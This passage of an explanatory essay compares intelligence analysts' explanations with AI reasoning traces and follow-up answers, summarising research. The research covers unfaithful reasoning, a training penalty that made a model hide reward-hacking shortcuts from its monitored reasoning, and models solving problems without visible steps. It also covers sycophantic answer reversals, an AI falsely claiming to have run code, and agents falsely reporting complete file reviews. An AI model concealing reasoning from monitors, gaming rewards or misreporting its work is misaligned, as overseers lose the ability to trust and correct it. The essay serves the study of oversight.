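*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for natural cases by changing parts of ordinary prompts and checking whether the model's behavior changes as its explanation would predict. In one example, a model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and said in its trace that it did so because the show was popular. The paper classes this as a false account of the cause. Other traces contained nothing false but left out so much of the decision that nobody could have predicted the model's action from them. The paper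 also describes earlier work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and gave reasoning to support each answer.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested a natural influence on how AI models judge sources by varying how a source described its methods and whether its statistics were possible. The models relied more on sources that sounded methodical, but impossible statistics made almost no difference. Both results held with reasoning switched on or off, so the effect was present without reasoning, and reasoning did not correct it. A model with this weakness might rate a fabricator's report highly because it was full of technical detail, as CIA weapons analysts did with Curveball. Its reasoning trace could then include sensible reasons for trusting the report, even though the report's style had strongly influenced the rating.

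### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Developers reward a model for good solutions and may penalize shortcuts, such as a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. In one of Google's training runs, such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes what followed. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. Anyone who monitored only those words would have thought that the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent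 by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so its figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

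The episode points to a problem with trying to improve AI explanations by grading them. If an agency rejected every AI draft whose trace mentioned the deputy director's opinion, and used those rejections in training, the AI might stop mentioning the opinion in its traces but still follow it as closely as before in its forecasts.

### When the steps have to be written down

The best defense of reasoning traces starts from a weakness in the hint experiment. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it does not need the trace, which can be a rationalization of an answer it has already settled on. But some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without written steps, much as most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. The model then has to work out the answer in the text, so a reader can see at least part of how it got there.

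This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. But a hint that gives away the answer makes a hard question easy, so the finding is weak evidence about tasks where a model has to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They made the hint hard enough that a model had to do a calculation to learn which answer it indicated. Models that used the hint then almost always wrote out the calculation, where a monitor could see it. Repeats on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have found the same pattern.

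This is good evidence that a model cannot easily hide an influence that takes many steps to apply, but one that takes no steps may go unmentioned even when the model needs the trace for the rest of the task. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in medical diagnosis. A model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They counted the trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis when forced to answer immediately.

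To measure the influence of one fact, such as the patient's sex, they ran each case up to 2,000 times with the fact in the prompt and without it. They then calculated:

minimum share influenced = (rate correct with the fact − rate correct without it) / rate correct with the fact

Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time when it has the patient's sex and 60 percent of the time when it does not. Then at least (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 25 percent, of the correct answers it gave with that information depended on it. If the traces are faithful, the patient's sex should appear as a reason at least that often.

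In the cases analyzed, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of Qwen3-8B's correct answers on average. A note about whether the patient might be taking a thyroid hormone influenced at least 24 percent. The traces almost never included either fact as a reason, though they may have repeated it at the start with the patient's other details.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model had considered these facts only after finishing its written steps. They took traces generated without the fact, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt while keeping the written steps unchanged. Adding the fact this way produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for the note. Most of the facts' influence had therefore come through the written steps, which they tilted toward one diagnosis without appearing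 as reasons. Similarly, an analyst who expects war may read every ambiguous intercept as a sign of it without ever writing that expectation down.

The models had at most 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The method can show that a certain share of answers must have been influenced, but not which ones. Even so, the findings fit those of Emmons and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace becomes reliable when the influence needs many consecutive steps. If they are right, a trace would be useful for finding a complicated scheme to mislead the reader, but much less so for finding deference to the deputy director or a lean toward last month's conclusion, which are much closer to what a reviewer of intelligence usually worries about.

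Models now need a trace of written reasoning for fewer tasks. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so even meaningless tokens let it do more. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added such filler before the answer and found that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task rose from 46 to 57 percent. A reader could not learn anything about the extra calculation from the filler.

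The newest models can solve much longer problems than earlier ones without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Researchers using data up to April 2026 had forecast that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

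*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not by design. The institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

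Nobody has measured how many minutes of unwritten reasoning a typical intelligence judgment needs. But once an analyst has read the thirteen reports on the submarines, weighing them against each other might well take less than 40 minutes. A model like Astra could perhaps weigh them without writing down the steps. Any trace it did generate would then resemble a trace from the original hint experiment more than one from the test by Emmons and colleagues.

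### Human and AI explanations compared

In both the stocking experiment and the hint experiment, researchers changed something and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. A printed hint is much easier to notice than the order of stockings on a table, so the results don't show that models are more honest than shoppers, even though models mentioned most hints in Young's study and shoppers never mentioned position. Young also tried a hint more like the order of the stockings, moving the wrong answer to the top of the list, but it changed only 186 answers and Young left it out of the comparison between hints. No experiment has yet given analysts and current models the same evidence and the same hidden influence, so nobody knows which of them explains intelligence judgments more faithfully.

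People and models may misstate the causes of their judgments for similar reasons. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people fill gaps in their self-knowledge with whatever cause seems plausible. Models learn to generate plausible causes from the many examples of people explaining themselves in their training text. In both cases the stated reason sounds sensible, which makes it harder for a reviewer to notice when it is false.

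An agency can save a trace that a model wrote before its answer, which gives AI some advantage over analysts, who usually reconstruct their reasons when they write the report or when someone asks. Analysts' notes and early drafts can serve the same purpose, but few analysts write down every consideration as it occurs to them. The advantage shrinks as models do more of their work without writing it in a trace.

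Analysts can also leave out reasons they know about. An analyst who raised a forecast from 60 to 75 percent to please the director may know this and still omit it from the report. A model's behavior can look similar when a hint appears in its trace but not in its answer. A reviewer who has the trace can see the omission, whereas an analyst may leave no record of the real reason. An analyst does, however, risk their career if that reason comes out.

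Reviewers have much more experience with human failings than with those of AI models. They know that analysts defer to directors, defend old forecasts and grow fond of their own sources, so they can ask about these things. Models share some of those tendencies but have others that few reviewers would think to ask about. For example, a few matching words can change which source a model cites.

Testing what influenced a model is much easier than testing what influenced an analyst. Bürger and colleagues could run the same case thousands of times with one fact removed, and the model had no memory of the earlier runs. Nobody can make an analyst forget the port official and judge the submarines afresh. In Heuer's studies, researchers had to infer the experts' real reasons from many separate judgments, and intelligence analysts seldom make enough similar judgments for that. An agency that runs such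 tests on its AI could therefore learn more about what influences the AI's forecasts than about what influences its analysts' forecasts, even if the AI's explanations were no better than the analysts'.

However, the same hidden influence may do more damage in a model than in an analyst. Analysts in one office have different blind spots, so a colleague may notice what the author missed. If the whole agency drafts with one model, a bias toward sources that sound methodical could affect every report, and a reviewer who used that model to check the drafts would probably share the bias.

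## How analysts are questioned before a report is approved

In US agencies, several people review a report before release to catch what the author missed. The analyst's supervisor normally reads it first and returns it with questions. Analysts in other offices and agencies who cover related subjects then comment on it, which the agencies call coordination. A specialist on oil might point out that the fuel lines in the submarine report would suit tankers just as well. More senior managers then approve the final text. For an urgent report, this process may take only hours.

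Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and uncertainty, consider plausible alternative explanations, acknowledge significant contrary information, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier published ones. Reviewers can ask about any of these. For example, a supervisor might ask what the agency wrote about the port last year and why the analyst now thinks otherwise.

### How the agencies approve an estimate

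National Intelligence Estimates go through the longest review, because they state the joint view of all the agencies. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, manages the work. Public notes to the National Intelligence Council's *National Intelligence Estimate* (2007) on Iran's nuclear program describe the main steps:

1. The council's senior specialist on the subject, called a national intelligence officer, prepares terms of reference. These set the main questions, the drafting responsibilities and the schedule, and the agencies comment on them.
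2. One or more analysts write a draft, and the council meets to critique it before the other agencies see it.
3. Representatives of the agencies go through the text line by line. They consult their agencies and assign a confidence level to each key judgment.
4. The representatives discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the information. The CIA's spying arm checks that the draft does not rely on any source that an agency has recalled or seriously questioned.
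5. The National Intelligence Board reviews the estimate. Its members are the heads of the agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs it.

The process normally takes at least several months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the finished report often includes a summary of what experts outside the government think.

The terms of reference determine what the drafters look for. The 2007 estimate did not assume that Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons, so the drafters had to examine the evidence for that intention. They openly stated their assumption that the leadership's strategic goals would stay much the same. If the terms of reference contain an unstated assumption, later reviewers may never question it, because they all start from it too.

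### Source reviews and dissents

After the failure over Iraq, the agencies that collect intelligence had to account for their sources more formally. The 2007 notes list five officials who had to submit a written assessment for each estimate, covering the strengths, weaknesses and overall credibility of the sources their agency had supplied for the critical judgments. These officials were the heads of the CIA's spying arm, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes satellite images), the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

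These reviews come from the collecting agencies, whereas the analyst writes the source summary statement. An agency head who has to submit a formal assessment cannot easily treat the agency's role as just passing on information, as defense officials did with Curveball. But each agency is still assessing its own sources, and it benefits if they are seen as reliable.

When the agencies disagree, the estimate identifies who disagrees and why. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003 and that the halt had lasted at least several years. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire program. Most agencies thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, but the State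 Department's bureau thought this unlikely before 2013 because it foresaw technical and management problems.

An official whose plans depended on Iran having no secret second program would learn from such a note that two of the participants were less sure, and could ask them about the gaps. Unanimity is harder to interpret, because the representatives may all have found the evidence convincing, or they may have settled on wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

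The public could see the dissents but very little of the analysis behind them. According to *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, the president ordered the release of the key judgments, which filled three pages of a 140-page analysis, against the wishes of the intelligence agencies.

### Grading and complaints

Review continues after publication. Directive 203 requires every agency to grade some of its finished products against the analytic standards and report to ODNI each year. ODNI also grades products from all the agencies on regions or subjects it selects. To find problems that the products don't show, ODNI confidentially surveys thousands of analysts and managers every year and interviews senior readers. It reports the results to Congress.

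Analysts who think a report is biased, or that someone has slanted it to suit a policy, can take the matter to an ombuds. Every agency must designate a person or office to handle such concerns. Analysts outside ODNI must try their own agency's channels first, but can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds if those fail or if they doubt the complaint will be kept confidential. The directive requires this ombuds to be a senior executive with no other job at ODNI, and allows them to counsel analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open inquiries. Confidentiality does not cover serious misconduct or violations of law or ethics.

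Van Gelder (2019) describes guidance for ODNI's grading under which two raters discuss a product and agree on a score for each standard, with written comments. A third rater then checks their work, and the scores go into a database.

Such scores mean little if different raters would give the same report very different grades. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested how closely raters agreed when using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's rating scale. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three raters for each report. The students had about half an hour to study the scale but did not practise using it.

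The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation among scores for the same report with the variation among all scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and they counted anything below 0.4 as poor. The students' agreement was 0.29. In a second experiment, 36 other students spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on a rating for a practice report, then rated new reports alone. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the correlation between the students' ratings and those of experienced evaluators rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

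Practice probably helps, but this is weak evidence of how much. The 95 percent confidence intervals for agreement ran from −0.33 to 0.65 without practice and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it, so chance alone could explain the difference. The second experiment also used the 13 reports on which raters had agreed least in the first, and agreement on those would probably have risen somewhat even without practice. Students who had practiced together also rated the same report, so they may have agreed partly because of habits their group had formed.

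Even after practice, raters disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, how accurate its judgments were and how clear its logic was. These qualities matter most to a reader who cannot check the conclusion. Marcoci and colleagues concluded that no one should grade a report alone.

Averaging the scores of several raters helps because one person's harshness or odd reading of the scale then counts for less. A larger experiment measured the gain by having 15 people, all with experience of marking essays, score the same 64 reports:

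| Number of raters averaged | Agreement (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Dropping the standard on charts and images raised the figure for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Some raters also complained that the scale rewarded reports for containing the right elements, even when those elements were weak.

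None of these raters worked for ODNI, whose staff have far more practice, discuss their scores, and grade harder material. In any case, averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share, and neither experiment tested whether highly rated reports contained more accurate forecasts.

### Four things that questions can do

A reviewer who sees the draft before release can question the analyst who wrote it, whereas a grader has only the text. The most obvious reason to do so is to learn what the report omits. If a supervisor asks how the port official learned of the submarine plan, the analyst may reply that the official overheard two captains at lunch. The supervisor could not have learned this from the report, which mentioned only the official's access to berthing schedules.

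Supervisors also ask questions whose answers they could look up themselves, to see how carefully the analyst has worked through the evidence. An analyst who can say at once that the satellite images of the port date from 4 January, and that cloud hid the eastern berths, has probably studied them.

Asking several questions can expose an inconsistency. Suppose the analyst says that the forecast would stand without the port official, but later says that the images and the harbor pilot could not support it by themselves. Even a supervisor who knows nothing about submarines can see that these statements contradict each other.

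Expecting to be questioned can also improve an analyst's report. An analyst who expects a skeptical supervisor to ask about tankers may look into them beforehand, which improves the report even if the supervisor never asks. This depends on the analyst caring how the questioning will go.

### When expecting questions improves judgment

Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarizes 266 experiments. The most frequent effect is that accountable people take longer to decide, but longer thought does not always lead to better judgment.

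*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people reached a judgment than what it was, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

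*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment on how people cope with having to justify an opinion, which depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position. People who know the audience's views and have not yet committed themselves tend to adopt an opinion the audience will accept. Those who don't know the audience's views consider more sides of the question, because an objection could come from any direction. People who have already taken a position mostly look for ways to defend it.

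Agency review has some of the features that help accountability improve judgment. Analysts know from the start that informed people with a good reason to ask will question them. But they usually know what their supervisor thinks, and they often have last year's report to defend. Coordination with other agencies may therefore help more than a supervisor's review, since analysts elsewhere have less predictable views and no stake in the first agency's old forecasts. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, so review is not necessarily beneficial.

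The effect of accountability also depends on the type of error. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* reports that accountability reduces biases that come from failing to use all the relevant information. Accountability might lead an analyst to reread the pilot's report carefully, but it cannot give the analyst a source at naval headquarters.

Most of this research used students in laboratories. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes one exception that is closer to intelligence work, in which professional regulators were given a task with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can improve regulators' recall and prevent them from giving too much weight to whatever they read last.

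Reviewers' standards raise a more serious doubt. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in most experiments where people had to justify their methods, nobody told them which methods the evaluators thought good, so they had to find an approach they could defend to anyone. Organizations, however, usually publish their standards, as ODNI does in Directive 203. An analyst who knows the standards can work to satisfy them, and if a recommended practice is poor, accountability will only make analysts follow it more faithfully.

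Patil and colleagues also note that a lot can depend on tone. "Justify your views" and "help us understand why you see it this way" ask for nearly the same thing, but the second implies that the analyst has something to contribute. Researchers do not yet know how large this effect is.

Pressure can also change which errors analysts make without reducing their number. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, explain this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the amount of evidence someone wants before raising the alarm. Suppose an analyst warns of 80 percent of real naval moves and gives false warnings in 20 percent of cases where nothing happens. After a missed move, angry managers demand that it never happen again. If the analyst becomes quicker to warn but no better at reading the evidence,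 catching 95 percent of moves would mean false warnings in about 48 percent of quiet cases. This assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both situations. The managers would see fewer missed moves and might conclude that the analyst had improved.

### The review of the 2002 Iraq estimate

The estimate on Iraq's weapons went through the same basic sequence of drafting, coordination and board approval, but much faster. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the agencies had completed it in under three weeks. Their representatives coordinated the draft in one day-long meeting, and there was no time for outside experts to review it. The committee concluded that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

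More time might have exposed how much depended on Curveball, but haste was only part of the problem, because CIA analysts had already dismissed warnings about him. Tetlock and Mellers warn that peer reviewers can miss errors when they think too much alike or when powerful people in the organization have intimidated them. Reviewers who all believed that Iraq had the weapons could have reached the same conclusion even after several months.

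The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that the evidence showed a comprehensive Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The bureau was right to doubt this, but the majority view remained the main judgment, and readers could disregard the dissent.

Slower reviews can fail too. In May 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they had high confidence that it had halted its weapons program in 2003. The two judgments do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can pause a program it means to resume. But in the later estimate the agencies also concluded that Iran seemed less determined than they had been judging since 2005, so "high confidence" had been too strong at least once. The National Intelligence Council printed the old and new judgments side by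 side, so readers could at least see the change.

### What the person answering has to bring

Questioning works only if the person who answers remembers doing the work. A supervisor who asks why the report leaves out the pilot's first statement needs to hear from whoever left it out. Analysts may be wrong about what swayed them, as people often are, but they can usually remember which files they opened, whom they called and which colleague objected. A supervisor can check those answers against notes and emails.

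The analyst also needs something to lose by bluffing. Supervisors and analysts work together for years, so an analyst caught bluffing once will have a harder time with every later draft. This gives the supervisor some reason to believe answers that nobody has time to check. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that people who must justify their methods may put effort into looking rigorous to their superiors instead of understanding the outside world.

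Finally, analysts must be free to give unwelcome answers, including "I don't know". In the 2007 estimate, for example, the agencies wrote that they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. But Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a supervisor has to find out whether "I don't know" reflects a gap in knowledge or only caution.

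An analyst can suffer more for dissenting than for admitting ignorance. Marcoci and colleagues recount an example from a Senate report. When the one US intelligence official who had met Curveball raised doubts about him, the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, though the reply did allow for "a sentence or two of warning". An analyst who gets such an answer has little reason to raise the next doubt. The ombuds offers some protection, because analysts can complain in confidence. As a further remedy, Tetlock and Mellers suggest scoring forecasts for accuracy, so that dissenters who suffer for an unpopular view can gain later if they prove right.

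## Asking an AI follow-up questions

Suppose an AI wrote the submarine forecast, and the supervisor asks it, as they would ask an analyst, why the draft gives so much weight to the port official. The AI replies within seconds with a polite, well-organized answer that is consistent with the draft. The same answer would be informative from an analyst who remembered the work and would face consequences for bluffing. How much the supervisor can learn from the AI's answer depends on how the AI produced it.

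### Where the answer comes from

A model generates its answer to a follow-up question from its input, as it does any other output. Besides the draft and the question, this input may include the documents it retrieved, a log of its searches and its earlier reasoning trace. Without these, the model has to infer the reasons for the draft from its text, like someone asked to explain another person's writing. A developer can also pass the conversation to a different model, which will then give reasons in the first person for a judgment it did not make.

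When a model answers a follow-up question, its input never contains a general record of its internal computation. But the model calculates essentially the same internal values when it processes the same text again, and it can use them to generate its answer. Some information about how it reached the forecast may therefore still be available in principle. Ordinary training does little to make the model report this information accurately, and the values change if the software has removed the trace from the input.

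An analyst may remember things that nobody wrote down, such as a colleague's objection over lunch. A model's parameters do not change when it writes a draft, so the only record of its work is the text that somebody saved. Analysts and models are more alike when asked why they reached a judgment, because people also fill gaps in their self-knowledge with plausible reasons. When asked what it did, a model with a complete log in its input could do better than an analyst relying on memory, if its answer matches the log.

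In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears recommend questioning an AI as a case officer would question a human source. All three are former US national security officers, and two of them once handled well-placed, articulate sources who filled gaps in their knowledge with inference, but whose reports all checked out for months. The three suggest follow-up questions such as "What are you assuming?" and "What would change your conclusion?" These are good questions to ask a person, and researchers have tested in several ways whether an AI's answers to them can be trusted.

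### Questioning copies separately

Detectives learn to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who are making up a story seldom make up the same details. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this idea to detect invented references without looking them up. They tested six models in four steps:

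1. Ask the model for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gives 1,000 titles.
2. Search the web for each exact title, and count it as invented if nothing comes up.
3. Ask the same model in three separate sessions who wrote the work.
4. Have the model estimate how much the three lists of authors overlap.

The share of invented titles ranged from 47 percent for GPT-4 to 77 percent for a version of Llama 2. For GPT-4, the overlap between author lists separated real titles from invented ones with a discrimination of 0.88, and asking ten times whether the title existed worked about equally well. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better. Combining both kinds of question gave the best results for every model.

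Like repeated sampling, the method fails when the model makes the same wrong guess each time. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it attributed the book to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

An agency can look up a citation in its own files faster than it can question several copies of a model. Questioning copies separately is more useful for things that no file contains, such as why a draft gives March as the date. If a supervisor asks five copies and they name five different main reasons, at least four of them are wrong. The supervisor would learn less if the copies agreed, because they have the same parameters and documents and would tend to make the same guess.

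The sessions have to be separate because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. In an example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not a prime number, then supported this by stating that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is actually 9,685. When asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. A supervisor who asks for reasons in the original conversation may therefore get a defense of an error that the same model would reject in a new session.

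### Objecting to an answer

When a supervisor questions a judgment, a good analyst rechecks the evidence and changes the judgment only if it was wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures whether a model drops a correct answer when a user objects without offering anything new, and whether it corrects a wrong answer when a user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answers would pass the first test and fail the second. As the paper's title indicates, training a model to resist objections can also make it less able to correct its answers when an objection is valid.

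When a user objects without giving a reason, small models are more likely to abandon a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. The two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped about 42 and 43 percent of their correct answers when a user pushed back, and corrected only 12.5 and 14 percent of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with 60 correct answers out of 100 would have about 40 after a user objected to all 100. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise finds that challenges without content make models abandon correct short answers but do not lead them to fix wrong ones.

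The results for leading models are more varied. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays on 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay gave the model a question, an earlier answer and one line from a user, then asked for the answer again. Models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice, so the researchers also ran every replay without the user's line and subtracted the rate at which answers changed in those runs.

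The table shows how many percentage points two of these lines added to the rate at which four models reversed their answers. The questions were short moral dilemmas with no agreed right answer.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer without giving a view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
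| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, a model's ranking when pressed with "Are you sure?" was almost unrelated to its ranking when pressed with a stated opinion. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers under either kind of pressure. An agency that tested its model only with "Are you sure?" would learn little about how it responds when the deputy director states an opinion.

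Both kinds of pressure had much more effect on close questions. The effect was nearly 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers had been split than when they had all agreed. Many intelligence forecasts are close questions, so if a supervisor remarks that the move seems unlikely, the model may repeat that view as its forecast.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which make it possible to tell whether a model corrected an error or just gave in to the user. In response to four of six polite objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, compared with 15 percent without an objection. About 85 to 94 percent of the replies with calculations ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work. When a user stated the opposite view, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A single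 figure for how often models change their answers would not distinguish between these behaviors.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that whether a model gives in to an objection or corrects itself depends on how long its reply is allowed to be. An objection that adds no new information can still help if the model has room to reason before it answers. So a supervisor should ask the AI to compare the thirteen reports again, without hinting at the preferred result or demanding a yes or no. This probably helps more with calculations than with facts the model has to recall, since with recalled facts there may be nothing to recompute.

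Written reasons can also make an error harder to correct. In a test on 21 sets of arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a worked calculation that contained one mistake. After both mild and stronger objections, the model abandoned the wrong answer less often than when it appeared without a calculation. It still corrected the flawed calculation in 57 percent of replies to mild objections and 38 percent of replies to stronger ones, compared with only 6 and 4 percent in which it abandoned a sound calculation. The protection that sound calculations gave did not clearly recur on new problems, so this is weak evidence. But for a supervisor, surviving an objection is not enough to show that an answer is right.

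### Asking what the AI did

Questions about an AI's actions should be easier to resolve than questions about its reasons, because the answers can be checked against a log. In 2025 Transluce, a research organization, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and described a program it claimed to have used to test it, although it had no tool for running programs. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. When the user asked for the real prime, it said it had closed the program and lost the number.

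An analyst who told this story would be lying, but Transluce suggested a different explanation for the model's behavior. OpenAI's software removed the reasoning trace between turns, so the model no longer had the text in which it had done the work it was being asked about. It had already described running a program, so the most likely continuation of the conversation was a plausible story.

Missing records cannot explain the newest results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review collections of files and report how they had done it. In one task, the model had to check a payments program before release. All the files fitted into each model's input, and nobody blocked the work or encouraged cheating. The researchers compared each report with the log of what the model had opened, counting a file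 as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the model's input.

In 68 percent of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 53 percent of those incomplete reviews, the model explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27 percent it did not mention the gap. The combined share of these misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models within a family were no less misleading. When six of the models were required to delegate parts of the work to other AI agents, they covered more files, but their remaining incomplete reviews were just as misleading or more so.

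These claims hid missed defects, which the researchers had planted in the files. Reviews with a false claim of completeness missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for reviews in which every file had been opened. Reviews with an acknowledged gap missed 77 percent, but their readers had been warned.

Smyth and colleagues built only five tasks. They designed them to be demanding, so the rates would probably be lower for shorter jobs. They judged final reports, not answers to later questions, but the reports did cover what the AI had read, which a supervisor might well ask about. If an AI claims in its report on the port that it considered all thirteen source reports, the supervisor should check the log. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses records of this kind to separate misleading accounts from honest reports of failure.

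The likely cause is training that rewards models for appearing to succeed. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced o3's false claims to graders that favored successful-looking attempts, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

Rewarding candor separately may work better. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of invented information. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9 percent, so it admitted about 93 percent of its inventions. It also made false admissions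 in 11 percent of all cases, so more than one admission in five was wrong. That error rate is worth accepting for a supervisor who can check each admission. The method cannot reveal mistakes the model does not recognize.

### Predicting the next answer

No log can show conclusively why a model reached a judgment. Researchers can still test whether an explanation is useful by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the facts change. Similarly, an analyst who explains that the forecast depends on the fuel lines helps the supervisor predict how it would change if the lines turn out to serve tankers.

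Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question in which one or two facts had changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs of questions and calculated:

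share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the explanations have removed 30 percent of the errors (0.09 / 0.30). The actual reductions ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations were of some use, which is better than one might expect from the hint experiments. Those experiments test for one hidden influence, while explanations can improve predictions in this test by correctly describing any of the ordinary influences.

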